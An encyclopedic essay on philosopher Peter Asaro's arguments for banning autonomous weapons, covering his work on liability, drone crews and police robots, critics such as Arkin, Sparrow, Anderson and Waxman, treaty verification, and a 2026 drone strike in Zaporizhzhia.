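# Peter Asaro on autonomous weapons and robot ethics: the case for a ban and the campaign behind it

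## Peter Asaro, the Stanford affiliation and the wider work on robot ethics

Peter Asaro is an American philosopher of technology who teaches media studies at The New School, a university in New York City. He is known mainly for arguing that no machine should decide to kill a person, and for his part in the campaign for a treaty against weapons that would do so. He set out the argument in a 2012 article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*. He has also written on legal liability for robots, the people who operate military drones, and armed police robots. Most of this work concerns who is responsible for the result when a machine does something that used to need a person's judgement.

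Asaro double-majored in philosophy and computing at Illinois Wesleyan University, and he traces his interest to a question a philosophy professor asked him there, "Can machines think?", according to *Peter Asaro Vs. the Killer Robots*, a profile that Stanford's Center for Internet and Society excerpted on its website. He then earned a master's degree in each subject and a doctorate in the history, philosophy and sociology of science at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. His dissertation, which the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* page dates to 2006, was about brain modelling and early computers from the 1940s to the 1960s.

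Asaro has also worked as an engineer. The New School's *Peter Asaro* page lists research in machine learning, robot vision and neuromorphic robotics (robots with circuits modelled on nervous systems), and work on the design of the language interface for Wolfram|Alpha, a program that answers factual and mathematical questions typed in ordinary English. He has helped to build programs that recognise things, which is relevant to several arguments below about what a program can and cannot recognise. He is now Professor of Media Studies, and his courses for autumn 2026 include Digital War and Media Ethics.

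### The Stanford affiliation

The Center for Internet and Society (CIS) is a programme on technology law and policy at Stanford Law School. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig founded it in 2000. According to its *About Us* page, CIS gets its money from the law school's general budget, donors, foundation grants and court settlements. Past donors include Google, Facebook and several carmakers, and CIS accepts only unrestricted gifts from donors.

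An affiliate scholar at CIS is a professor, usually from another university, whom the center selects for a formal two-year affiliation. According to Stanford CIS's *Apply Today* (2012), applicants for the 2012 round had to propose a specific project with a timetable. The position was unpaid and either side could end it at any time, so the affiliation is not a Stanford job or faculty appointment.

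The earliest record of Asaro as a Stanford CIS affiliate is the center's *CIS Affiliates 2012-2014 Announced*, from October 2012, and the byline of the 2012 article also names the affiliation. The center listed him again for 2014 to 2016. It is unclear whether he is still an affiliate. His profile was still on the CIS site in June 2026, but the center's *People* page in July 2026 did not include him among its nearly sixty affiliates, several of whom were from the 2012 group.

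Most of what appeared under the CIS name is republished material. Stanford CIS's *Peter Asaro* profile contains abstracts of his papers and short extracts from press interviews. The items from early 2013 include a drone sighting near JFK airport, an anti-drone measure in Charlottesville, Virginia, and an unrelated discussion of online gambling in New Jersey. Later items cover autonomous weapons, product liability and police robots. The academic papers appeared in journals and edited books unconnected with the center.

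### Autonomous weapons, drones and the law of war

An autonomous weapon system selects targets and starts using potentially lethal force without a specific human decision. Suppose an army wants to stop supplies from reaching the front along a certain road. With a remotely piloted drone, a pilot and a sensor operator, perhaps thousands of kilometres away, watch the road on a screen, pick out a truck and fire at it. With an autonomous weapon, the army's staff load a description of a military truck into the software and send the aircraft to patrol the road for six hours. The software compares the shape and heat of each passing vehicle with the description, and the aircraft attacks when one matches. No person chooses that particular truck, and the staff may not know it was there until after the attack.

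Asaro made the same distinction when he commented on new missiles for a press article, *Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill*, which CIS excerpted. He was concerned with whether humans designate the targets or the systems are "automatically deciding what is a target".

International humanitarian law (IHL), which includes the Geneva Conventions, governs conduct in armed conflict. Its two most relevant rules here are distinction and proportionality. Distinction allows attackers to aim at combatants and military objects, but never at civilians. In the road example, the driver may be a farmer who bought an old army truck, and an attack on him would breach the rule if the attacker meant to hit civilians or had not tried to find out whether he was one. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. If the truck does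 carry ammunition but has stopped beside a clinic, someone has to weigh the expected harm to patients against the military advantage of destroying the ammunition, and the law gives no formula for doing so. Asaro (2012), in *On Banning Autonomous Lethal Systems* (the title on the CIS site; the journal printed *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems*), argues that both rules already presuppose human judgement.

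### Liability for what a machine does

Asaro's work on liability covers any software that acts without supervision, including self-driving cars and weapons. *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Asaro, 2016) is his fullest account of the problem, which is how to keep holding people legally liable when such systems break the law or hurt someone. He wrote the paper with a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology.

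The usual liability rules fail for these systems because they are unpredictable and also act on their own without being legal persons. A manufacturer normally answers for harm that it could have foreseen. Courts ask whether it knew of the danger, whether a reasonable person should have seen it coming, or whether standard industry practice would have revealed it. When a system keeps learning after its sale, its behavior depends on data that its designers never saw, so the answer to all three questions may be no. If someone uses a hammer as a weapon, that person is liable rather than the hammer's maker, but with a learning system there may be no such user to blame.

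Criminal law helps even less, because prosecutors must show that someone intended the crime or showed criminal negligence by ignoring a foreseeable risk. People who deploy a complex system may have done neither. In slides for a talk, Asaro (2017) applied this point to war, stating that war crimes require intent and listing "nobody" among those who might be responsible for an autonomous weapon.

The 2016 paper then reviews existing civil-law remedies. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect full damages from the richest of the parties at fault. Asaro expects manufacturers to respond by locking their products against modification, which would hurt hobbyists and open-source developers. Strict liability makes one designated party pay whatever happens, as the law does with the keeper of a tiger. He thinks this would slow the adoption of useful machines or drive their makers out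 of business. It is also hard to tell whether a machine that can change itself is still tame. Insurance could spread the cost, but only if actuaries can estimate the risk, which raises the problem of prediction again. Asaro would rather fundamentally rethink the legal concepts of agency and responsibility, though he admits it is not yet clear how that might work.

Asaro's case against strict liability is the weak point. Strict liability does not depend on foresight, so unpredictability does not undermine it as it does ordinary product liability. Asaro also concedes that unpredictability alone would not rule out liability, because the law could hold liable whoever introduced it. His remaining objection is a prediction that strict liability would slow innovation, and he gives no evidence of how large the effect would be. This is hardly an objection in the case of weapons, since someone who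 wants a ban will not mind if the fear of paying damages makes armies and their suppliers hesitate.

In an earlier chapter, "A Body to Kick, but Still No Soul to Damn" (2011), Asaro asked whether the law could treat the robot itself as the culprit. The title adapts an old complaint that a corporation has no soul to damn and no body to kick, since a robot does have a body. The 2016 paper draws on the chapter in noting that calling a robot a fictitious person, as the law does with a company, does not settle how to punish it or whether the offender is one copy of a program or every copy.

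In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch draw on corporate criminal liability to explore direct criminal liability for an AI system when no human offender is behind the harm. Courts convict companies, which have no minds, so the lack of a soul cannot be a complete objection to punishing an AI system. The comparison is less effective against Asaro's puzzle about copies, because a program may lack the register entry and bank account that a company has.

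### The divided work of drone crews

Many people can be held responsible for what a remotely piloted drone does, but each of them does only part of the job. In *The Labor of Surveillance and Bureaucratized Killing*, Asaro (2013) examines the nature of this work and its effects on the people who do it. He describes it as a product of scientific management, the tradition that began with Frederick Taylor's method of breaking skilled labour into small tasks that managers can measure and supervise. The military has divided the drone crew's work in a similar way, and it has also divided the decision to kill among people whom the chain of command designates as responsible.

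Asaro calls the result "bureaucratized killing". A Utrecht University summary of the paper notes that operators watch a target for hours, intimately but from a great distance, and are physically safe but under heavy stress. The work also takes many people, which the word "unmanned" obscures.

This complicates the debate on autonomous weapons. If one person watches, another identifies the target and a third approves the strike, it is already hard to say who decided to kill, even though nobody would call the system autonomous. A rule that only requires a human somewhere in the process would protect very little. Advocates of a ban therefore tend to ask for meaningful human control, which means that a human with enough time, information and responsibility decides on the use of force.

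The evidence in the paper is second-hand. For the psychological part, Asaro relied on military studies, journalism and a short film by the artist Omer Fast, *5,000 Feet is the Best* (2011), based on an interview with a drone pilot. By contrast, M. C. Elish's dissertation on the same kind of labour, *24/7*, drew on fourteen months of fieldwork between 2010 and 2015 among people who deployed, planned or assessed US Air Force drone operations. Security rules restrict what aircrews may discuss, and only a handful of pilots and sensor operators have spoken openly, as *Airmen and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* points out. These limits on access excuse the thin evidence, but the paper's account of how operators experience their work is still best read as a hypothesis.

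### Police robots

In July 2016, police in Dallas, Texas, killed a gunman with an explosive charge mounted on a remotely controlled bomb-disposal robot. In a press comment that CIS republished from *What does Dallas's 'bomb robot' mean for the future of policing?*, Asaro compared the event with the use of Predator drones abroad. In his academic work on the subject, *Hands up, Don't Shoot!*, Asaro (2016) asks how engineers should design a robot to interact with people if it may use violence, or whether they should rule violence out from the start. He calls this the "deadly design problem".

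A robot might be able to recognise raised hands, but applying the law on the use of force is much harder. Police may generally use lethal force only against an imminent threat of death or grave bodily harm, a stricter standard than soldiers work under. Asaro noted in his slides that a robot would need both a physical model of the scene and a psychological model of what the person intends to apply this standard. A man holding a kitchen knife may be about to attack someone or about to put it down, and the two can look the same to a camera. Asaro concludes that researchers should adopt a moratorium on designing any robot that deploys violent and lethal force against humans, and should consider laws and codes of ethics to prohibit such robots.

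Officers who kill usually say that they were defending themselves, but "a robot has no right to self-defense", Asaro argued in comments that CIS excerpted from *A New York Lawmaker Wants to Ban Police Use of Armed Robots*. This argument does not depend on what software can recognise. He also fears that exceptional uses will become routine. American police created SWAT teams, their heavily armed special units, for bank robberies and armed riots, and now use them mostly to serve drug warrants, as many as 60,000 times a year.

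Asaro turns to race in a companion paper, *Will #BlackLivesMatter to RoboCop?* He doubts that a machine would police more fairly merely because it has no prejudices of its own. If software sends patrols where earlier data show the most police encounters, the robots will go mainly to poor and minority neighbourhoods. They will have more encounters and make more arrests there, and the new data will justify sending still more patrols. Robots could contribute to this loop even if they treated every individual correctly.

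The moratorium covers more than the argument from recognition can justify. Paul Scharre, who helped create US policy on autonomous weapons, pointed out in *San Francisco Considers Allowing Law Enforcement Robots to Use Lethal Force* (Shapiro and Scott, 2022) that police robots are not autonomous. In Dallas a human judged the threat and set off the charge, so the robot didn't need software that could read intentions. The argument from self-defence does apply to remote control, but it leaves out cases in which police kill to protect other people. The law professor Ryan Calo had such a case in mind when he said "No court would find a legal problem here" in a comment on Dallas collected by Stanford CIS.

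Others think that robots could make policing less violent. Yana Welinder argues that sending a robot to face an armed suspect removes the immediate danger to an officer and much of the reason to shoot. The robot could then use less force to help with the arrest. Hamilton and Shackelford (2025), in *Robocops to the Rescue?*, want policing reform to include robots because fewer face-to-face encounters would mean fewer chances for misconduct. Calo, Welinder and Shackelford have all been CIS affiliates, like Asaro, so the center has no shared position on the matter.

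Asaro accepts part of this, since he mentions in his slides that a robot could disrupt a threat without lethal force. The disagreement is about lesser force, such as a robot that restrains or disables a suspect. Welinder's proposal depends on such force, while a moratorium on violent robots would seem to exclude it, at least if "violent" covers more than deadly force. Tom Williams and Kerstin Haring go further in *No Justice, No Robots* (2023), calling on roboticists to refuse all collaboration with the police, whether or not the robot carries a weapon.

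## Why a machine may not decide to kill: the 2012 argument and its critics

Early objections to autonomous weapons mostly concerned what the machines could not do, such as tell combatants from civilians. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) shares these concerns but looks for an objection that would still hold if engineers fixed the technical problems. He argues that nobody may hand a machine the decision to kill, however accurate the machine is.

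Asaro defines such a machine using the US Air Force's "kill chain", which divides an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Software can do much of this without making a weapon autonomous in his sense. A Reaper drone can take off, navigate and hold an orbit by itself, but it would become an autonomous weapon system only if it also carried out the "target" or "engage" step without direct human control. Separate machines can also form one autonomous system, such as a surveillance drone, a computer on another continent and a missile launcher with no person intervening between them.

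Asaro argues that having a human in the loop, who makes each decision to use force, is necessary but not sufficient. He imagines a poorly trained person watching a stream of designated targets on a screen, who must verify each one and press a button. This person "may be no better than an automaton". He therefore calls for suitable training as well as the time, information and responsibility that make up meaningful human control. Even an experienced officer would fail this standard with only three seconds per target. Asaro also anticipates that an army could rush its operators until they performed no better than software, then argue that the software was no worse. He replies that the standard should be good human judgement, and that people who design systems to rush their operators are acting irresponsibly.

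### The argument in steps

Asaro does not number his premises, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. IHL addresses human agents, and applying its rules to a particular case takes interpretation and judgement.
2. People have rights to life and to due process, and due process is a right to have human beings reason about one's case.
3. Someone with the authority to kill may pass it only to another responsible agent, and must then oversee that agent.
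4. A killing is legitimate only if it is not arbitrary, and nothing can guarantee this without human judgement.
5. An autonomous weapon system is not a responsible agent, and no human judges the particular case when it attacks.
6. Therefore nobody may delegate to such a system the authority to start using lethal force.

Asaro supports the premise about interpretation with the rules on civilians who join the fighting. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, and guidelines from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) set three tests for deciding when someone is doing so. Applying the tests to a man who stands on a roof, watches an army convoy pass and talks on his phone requires interpreting what he is doing.

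- **Threshold of harm.** The act must be likely to damage a party's military operations, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects. The man meets this test if he is reporting the convoy's position to the enemy, but not if he is telling his wife that the road is blocked.
- **Direct causation.** The harm must follow in one causal step, or the act must be an integral part of a coordinated operation that causes it. A call that guides a mortar crew counts. A remark to a cousin, which reaches the crew a day later, does not.
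- **Belligerent nexus.** The man must be acting in support of one side and to the detriment of the other. If soldiers from the convoy are attacking villagers and he is helping his neighbours to defend them, his act lacks this connection, even if soldiers get hurt.

A camera would record the same man and the same phone in every version. To tell the versions apart, someone has to understand the tactics, the likely chain of events and what the man is trying to do. Asaro notes that the ICRC calls these tests guidelines because they help a moral agent interpret a situation.

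The example shows that the decision takes interpretation, but not that only a human can interpret. A drone operator with the same video might not know what the man was doing either. Asaro wrote in 2012 that no known algorithm could consider contradictory legal perspectives and draw insight from them. Language models can now argue both sides of a legal case, so this part of his argument is weaker now. However, he also thinks that human judgement is part of what justice is, and that no level of performance would therefore make a machine an acceptable substitute for a judge.

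The premise about due process rests on that claim. A defendant can question a rule, dispute how it applies and appeal to another person's understanding. The argument is convincing for courts, and also for police, border guards and prison guards, to whom Asaro extends his principle. It is less convincing on a battlefield, where a soldier gets no hearing from a human enemy either. The attacker still has a duty there to think about the lives at stake before firing.

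### The ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks that software could follow the law of war. His proposed "ethical governor" would check each planned attack against constraints that programmers had derived from that law, the rules of engagement and the commander's orders, and would block any attack that broke one. Arkin does not claim that the robot would be a moral agent. He explains that, to a roboticist, autonomy simply means delegating decisions to a machine that a human has programmed in advance.

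Arkin expects such a robot to behave better than soldiers. It could risk its own destruction to confirm a target, it would feel no fear or anger, and it could quickly combine information from many sensors. Asaro replies that the rules of international humanitarian law, unlike those of chess, need fresh interpretation in each situation. He adds that remote control already takes soldiers out of danger, which removes much of the fear and haste without automating the decision to kill.

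Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who founded ICRAC with Asaro and two others, makes a more basic objection in *Robots and Respect* (2016). He argues that a program able to tell murder from lawful killing would still not grasp why murder is a great evil. He also rejects the idea that the robot could ask a human about hard cases, because recognising a hard case takes the same judgement as resolving it. That seems too strong, since people often refer a problem to someone else because they can see that it is beyond them. A program could do something similar by stopping whenever its confidence was low. Sparrow is more convincing when he points out that a weapon which has to ask for help loses its speed and its ability to work without a radio link.

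Sparrow nevertheless concedes a good deal to Arkin. Few civilians are present in anti-submarine warfare or air combat, and tanks have distinctive shapes and heat signatures. He accepts that, within a limited area, machines might distinguish such targets more reliably than people do. The main remaining difficulty would be recognising an enemy who has surrendered or can no longer fight. A warship whose whole crew is struggling to keep it afloat may look on radar like one that is ready to fire.

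### Ten wrongful deaths or thirty

Suppose a machine wrongly kills 10 people in 1,000 engagements, and soldiers in the same situations wrongly kill 30. Asaro would still forbid the machine to decide. He agrees that fewer errors are desirable, but he requires human review of "any automated process, however good it might be". He thinks something has gone wrong even when the machine was right, because nobody considered whether the person it killed should die.

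If the machine classifies people so well, Asaro would have it advise the soldiers instead and let them decide. But the soldiers might add errors by overriding it. If they corrected 4 of the machine's 10 mistakes but made 9 new ones by firing against its advice, there would be 15 wrongful deaths, half as many as the soldiers would cause alone but 5 more than the machine would. Asaro does not discuss this case, and his principle implies that an army should accept the 5 extra deaths. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) raises the objection that insisting on human control might "preserve moral purity while permitting greater actual harm".

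A different design avoids the extra deaths. The soldier decides whether to fire, but the weapon stays locked if the machine classifies the target as protected. This prevents the 9 new mistakes, and the soldiers' 4 corrections bring the total down to 6. The design is compatible with Asaro's principle, under which a machine may not start an attack but may prevent one. In effect, it adds Arkin's governor to a weapon that a human controls. However, some lawful targets escape and every shot takes longer, which could lead to deaths elsewhere. Asaro's rule therefore conflicts with saving lives mostly when there is no time or no radio link for a person to decide.

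Sparrow objects to comparing totals at all. He argues that an army that deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse itself by saying that others kill three. He is right about deliberate and negligent killing, but his argument applies less clearly to the machine's 10 mistakes, which might remain even after its makers and users have taken every reasonable care. Every weapon has some failure rate, and people don't treat every failure as a crime.

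If machines become better than people at applying the rules, Asaro's claim that they cannot interpret the law fails. His premise about responsible agents holds up best, since accuracy does not make a machine answerable for what it does. However, a commander who launches the weapon could accept responsibility for everything it attacks, which would mean one human decision per launch instead of one per target. The premise about arbitrary killing depends on what "arbitrary" means. If it means "without good reasons", a machine that applied the right criteria consistently would not kill arbitrarily. If it means "without human judgement", the premise assumes what Asaro wants to prove. His case would then rest on the demand that a person consider each life separately.

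### Whether the principle is a bare intuition

Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who oppose a ban, anticipated this demand in "Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers" (2012). They say the objection rests on "a moral principle that one either accepts or does not". If they are right, Asaro has no argument to offer someone who doesn't share the intuition.

Asaro answers that the principle is already implicit in IHL and in the structure of law generally. He argues that legal processes need a human legal agent, whether or not morality does. This is only partly right. The law of war does rely on people to interpret it, but the drafters of the 1949 Geneva Conventions had no alternative in view, and their assumption that soldiers would be human does not amount to a rule requiring it. Some lawyers deny that IHL contains any rule against delegating the decision, and Asaro himself wants states to write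 one into a treaty.

An intuition may be enough to support a ban. ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a personal essay that the group did not endorse, proposes the dictum "machines shall not decide to kill" as the core of a convention. Its author had found that almost everyone who considered the idea of machines making that decision thought it abhorrent. States can agree to ban something because people find it abhorrent, without first showing that existing law forbids it.

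### Doubts about dignity

Asaro mentions dignity only briefly in his 2012 argument, but many later arguments for a ban depend on it. The usual claim is that a machine cannot understand the value of a life, so it degrades the person it kills.

The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher thinks people use the word "dignity" too freely. As Sharkey (2018) reports in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, he applies it only to individuals, never to humanity as a whole, and ties it to a short list of basic rights, such as freedom from severe humiliation. Autonomous weapons could violate these rights by making civilians live in dread, but so could missiles and drones under remote control. In his view, the lack of a human decision would make no difference. Sharkey also records the reply that each delegated killing might offend the dignity of that particular victim, so the argument need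 not mention humanity as a whole.

Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist who supports a ban, accepts that autonomous weapons are against human dignity but advises campaigners not to rely on this argument, because other weapons are against it too and people disagree about what dignity means. She finds it more convincing that machines lack the understanding to apply international humanitarian law, and sees no good reason to expect that they will acquire it. Her advice makes the case for a ban easier to explain but also easier to refute, because a machine with enough understanding to apply the law would defeat the argument she prefers.

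The philosopher Patrick Lin addressed a UN meeting on killer robots and adapted his testimony for Defense One (2015). He was asked whether such weapons violate the right to life or the "laws of humanity". According to Sharkey, he concluded that the idea of dignity needed more work. He also suggested that a robot might be able to wound an enemy where a soldier would kill, because it has no life of its own to protect.

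Sparrow starts from Thomas Nagel's view that even in war we must treat an enemy as a person, in a relationship between one human being and another. A robot that chooses its own victims seems to break that relationship. But Sparrow points out that an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates does not know whom it will kill either, and that a landmine kills whoever steps on it. If the officer can still stand in the right relationship to the missile's victims, so can a commander who launches a robot.

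Sparrow saves the argument by appealing to convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes no suffering, yet it is a war crime because it expresses contempt, and what counts as contempt depends partly on social convention. Most people already think that sending a robot to kill expresses deep disrespect, so he concludes that it does and that this justifies a ban. He admits that this case is weaker than critics of the weapons might like. It would weaken further if people got used to the weapons.

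### Kahn's alternative to prohibition

Leonard Kahn agrees that autonomous weapons raise a concern about dignity, but thinks that dignity can also count in their favour. In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* (2022), he takes Asaro as the clearest example of "Prohibitionism" and proposes "Restrictionism" instead. In his view, an attack in a just war shows basic respect for dignity if it is militarily necessary, distinguishes combatants from civilians, does not target civilians and minimises incidental harm to them. Whether a machine can meet this standard depends on how good the technology is.

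Kahn asks the reader to imagine an officer in a just war who has to capture a position. The only soldiers available would probably attack civilians, while a very advanced autonomous weapon would be likely to spare them. Kahn thinks the officer may use the weapon, and must use it if capturing the position would also prevent large-scale assaults on civilians. Even if disciplined soldiers are available, Kahn thinks the officer should choose the weapon if it is better than they are at sparing civilians and nothing else counts against it.

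Kahn is willing to grant that death by machine expresses contempt, as if the enemy were vermin. But he ranks this contempt below violations of "basic" dignity, which damage a person's ability to live a self-directed life. He counts failing to protect civilians as a basic violation, so he puts preventing it first. He admits that he asserts this ranking "rather dogmatically".

Kahn's cases leave out Asaro's preferred option, in which the machine proposes targets and a person approves each one. To rule this out, Kahn would have to add that the enemy is jamming the radio or that there is no time for approval. Under Asaro's principle, the officer would then have to send the worse soldiers or let the assaults go on, and Asaro's only answer is the general claim that no end justifies every means. Kahn's example is a serious problem for an absolute rule, though Kahn conceded in 2022 that few if any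 existing weapons could tell civilians from combatants better than well-trained soldiers.

### The 2025 statement

Asaro returned to the moral argument on 13 May 2025, when he delivered ICRAC's *Statement on Ethical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee* (2025) at the United Nations. ICRAC argues that the values at stake in a proportionality judgement, from homes to human lives, are not numbers, so any figure a programmer assigns to them is arbitrary. It considers training software to learn these values from data worse, because then no person takes responsibility for what the software learns.

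This improves on the 2012 argument in one way, since it explains why more computing power would not help. Adding up figures faster does not make them the right figures. But people also have to compare these things when they decide whether to attack, and ICRAC does not show that a commander's unspoken weighting is less arbitrary than an explicit one. Instead, it settles the question by choice of words, declaring that any life lost by an algorithm's decision is "by definition, taken arbitrarily".

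The statement also follows the ICRC's two-tier approach. Under human supervision, regulated systems could target objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, but not people. Asaro argued that the aim of war is to remove the enemy's ability to use force. Someone who attacks a tank is trying to destroy that ability and accepts that the crew may die, whereas a machine built to hunt people is meant to kill them. Its designers would also have "pre-authorized" the moral judgement to kill before anyone knew who the victims would be.

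This is a retreat from 2012, when Asaro wanted an informed human decision about human lives "in each and every use of force". When software selects a tank as a target, the crew can still be killed without anyone having weighed their lives. The ethics of war has long distinguished between aiming at a threat and aiming at a person, and that distinction may justify treating the two attacks differently. But this adds a new argument to Asaro's case, about what the attacker intends, and his earlier premises about due process and arbitrary killing do not support it.

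### The Martens Clause

Asaro's later legal argument is in "Jus Nascendi, Robotic Weapons and the Martens Clause" (2016), a chapter in the collection *Robot Law*. The Martens Clause first appeared in the Hague Convention of 1899, according to ICRC (2017), and versions of it are in the Geneva Conventions and their protocols. Under the clause, in cases that no treaty covers, civilians and combatants remain protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

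This could fill the gap that Anderson and Waxman found. If conscience is a source of law, the feeling that machines should not kill people has legal weight even where no treaty mentions machines. Human Rights Watch urged governments in 2018 to examine autonomous weapons under the clause, and Mauri uses it in *The Holy See's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* to assess the Vatican's call for a ban. On a narrower reading, the clause only restates that customary law still applies to matters that treaties do not cover. Some lawyers hold that neither reading prevents the development or use of these weapons.

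Public conscience also includes a sense of duty, so an opinion poll cannot settle what it requires. Asaro allows in his chapter that polls can help show which way it leans, but they would have to distinguish people who object to autonomous weapons on principle from those who object because today's machines make mistakes, and who might welcome better ones. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, tries to isolate the principled objection by asking whether people agree with three statements: that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using lethal ones is morally unacceptable. None mentions accuracy or civilian casualties, so they come closer to Asaro's principle than simply asking whether people support or oppose the weapons would.

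## What a ban would cover and whether it could work

In the second half of his 2012 paper, Asaro proposes a treaty that would prohibit a way of deciding to use force. Arms control treaties usually prohibit a weapon itself, such as nerve gas or landmines, because of what it does to people. Under Asaro's treaty, the same missile would be lawful if a person had considered the target and unlawful if software had selected the target and fired. He leaves the detailed definitions to negotiators.

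The treaty would not need a list of weapons, so a new kind of drone would not be exempt just because nobody had anticipated it. The drawback is that compliance would be hard to verify, since a photograph of a weapon doesn't show whether a person decides when it fires.

### Mines, missile defence and armour

A landmine fits Asaro's definition of an autonomous weapon system, since the soldier who buries it does not know who will step on it. Asaro calls mines precursors of autonomous weapons. The 1997 Ottawa Convention already bans antipersonnel mines for the states that have joined, but not anti-vehicle mines. Asaro's principle would seem to cover both, because an anti-vehicle mine also kills people whom nobody has considered.

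Missile defence is a harder case. The US Navy's Aegis system has four levels of human control, and at the most automatic level it fires without any human action, because several fast missiles may arrive before the crew can decide about each one. A missile has nobody aboard, so on a strict reading Asaro's principle does not apply. But the object on the radar may be an aircraft with people aboard. In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser with Aegis shot down an Iranian airliner. Anderson and Waxman (2012), in *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers*, blame a mistaken identification by the system, which the crew trusted, while the US Navy's inquiry blamed the crew for misreading correct data. On either account, having a human make the decision did not prevent the deaths.

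Reactive armour consists of explosive plates on a tank that go off when a projectile hits them. No crew could approve the detonation in time, and the blast can kill a soldier standing nearby. Asaro says negotiators could debate exemptions for such armour and for missile defence, but he does not say on what grounds. The obvious ground is that both act against incoming munitions faster than a person could react. That is sensible, but it means accepting speed as an excuse for leaving out the human decision, and an army whose drones fight other drones could use the same excuse.

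The remaining borderline case is the supervisor who must rush through a stream of machine-chosen targets. Asaro does not count this supervisor's approval as a real decision. His opponents Anderson and Waxman see the same difficulty. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, their 2013 revision of the earlier paper, they write that full autonomy is easy to define in the abstract, but that it is hard to judge whether an operator's role is robust enough. Whether a ban covered such a system would depend on training and workload, and the answer could change from one shift to the next.

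### How an inspector could check

In response to doubts about enforcement, Asaro argues that every arms control treaty is difficult to implement and that this one should be no worse than others. He does not explain how an inspector would work, which is the weakest part of his practical case. Anderson and Waxman point out that the treaties on chemical and biological weapons have worked largely because everyone agrees on what the forbidden product is. An inspector can take a sample of a chemical, but two drones may differ only in a software setting that makes one of them wait for approval, and an army could change that setting after the inspector left.

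A treaty could help inspectors by requiring every system to log what the operator saw and when the operator approved the attack. If a log showed that one person approved 300 attacks in an hour, an average of 12 seconds per target, an inspector could reasonably conclude that the operator had not considered each target properly. But armies can alter logs, and they would hesitate to hand over real ones that reveal how they fight.

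A treaty could also require a radio link. Anderson and Waxman cite a 2011 British defence ministry report according to which any armed unmanned aircraft would have to keep a two-way data link with its controllers. An inspector can look for an antenna. If a drone has no means of communication, nobody can have approved its target late in the flight, but the presence of a link does not prove that somebody did. Inspection would therefore be better at exposing some violations than at confirming that an army complies. Anderson and Waxman also doubt that armies would keep the link, because it is one of the easiest parts of the system to attack.

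### Inevitable, and in small steps

Anderson and Waxman's doubt about the link is part of a broader case against a treaty. They expect better sensors and computers to make autonomous weapons possible, and say armies want them to keep up with faster combat and protect their own soldiers. Their example is a small robot that scouts for peacekeepers in a city with snipers. In one version, it looks for enemy weapons and alerts a soldier, who decides whether to fire. In the next, it fires unless the soldier vetoes the attack. Then the enemy learns to jam the link to the soldier, so the designers cut it and leave the robot to its programming.

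Humans lose control of weapons gradually, through changes that each solve a practical problem. Anderson and Waxman conclude that states will never agree on which systems a treaty prohibits. They also expect the states most likely to use the weapons to stay out of a treaty or cheat, and cheating is easier when driverless cars and care robots use similar technology. They add that a ban on development would prevent anyone from finding out whether autonomous weapons could eventually spare more civilians than human soldiers do. They would prefer that governments review each weapon under existing law and gradually develop shared standards. Early systems might follow strict rules, such as holding fire whenever a person is within a set distance of the target.

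Asaro answers that calling autonomous weapons inevitable confuses inventing a technology with adopting it. His example is the electric car, which in 2012 was a century old and still did not seem certain to replace petrol cars. Electric cars have since become common, but subsidies and emissions rules are a large part of the reason, so the example still supports his point that adoption depends on policy. As for small steps, he argues that each can look acceptable even when together they lead to an unacceptable result, and he takes this as a reason to set a limit in advance.

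Asaro is right that a line can be drawn even where change is gradual. People mature gradually, but the law still sets a voting age. The worry about states that refuse to join is more serious. He answers that the bans on landmines and cluster munitions made these weapons harder to produce at a profit and to use without repercussions, even though they did not end their use. In 2013 his opponents accepted that many people would call the landmine ban quite successful, but they considered it an exception. Early attempts to prohibit submarines and military aircraft had failed, leaving only rules on how to use them, although the ban on poison gas had largely held.

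The landmine ban looks weaker now than it did then. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the Ottawa Convention because they feared a Russian attack. A ban may well change what armies buy in peacetime but still lose member states when those states expect to need the weapon.

### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

Asaro wrote in 2012 that autonomous weapon systems did not yet exist. This was doubtful, since mines meet his definition and he conceded that simple systems could already combine the essential elements. But weapons that search for and select their own targets were not in wide use, and Anderson (2017) still called autonomous weapons "merely hypothetical" and asked why a treaty was urgent.

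Autonomous weapons in the Ukraine war have since developed in small steps, as Anderson and Waxman described. Russia and Ukraine have been increasing their work on drones with machine vision since at least mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025). Most of these drones lock on to a target only after an operator has picked it. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, April 2026) describes a Russian drone, the V2U, that selects targets independently and uses visual markings to coordinate with others in its group.

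The best-documented deaths came on 6 July 2026, when Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the investigation by *The New York Times*, which relied on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. They say about six drones flew together without transmitting radio signals. The Molniya drones had cameras but no antennas. The one that killed the three people carried a small Nvidia computer, a civilian product that costs a few hundred dollars. The computer was unencrypted, so the experts could examine its stored terrain images, used for navigation, and its code for recognising targets.

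The investigators believe an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where its software was to pick the final target, probably a propane tank. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before reaching the target.

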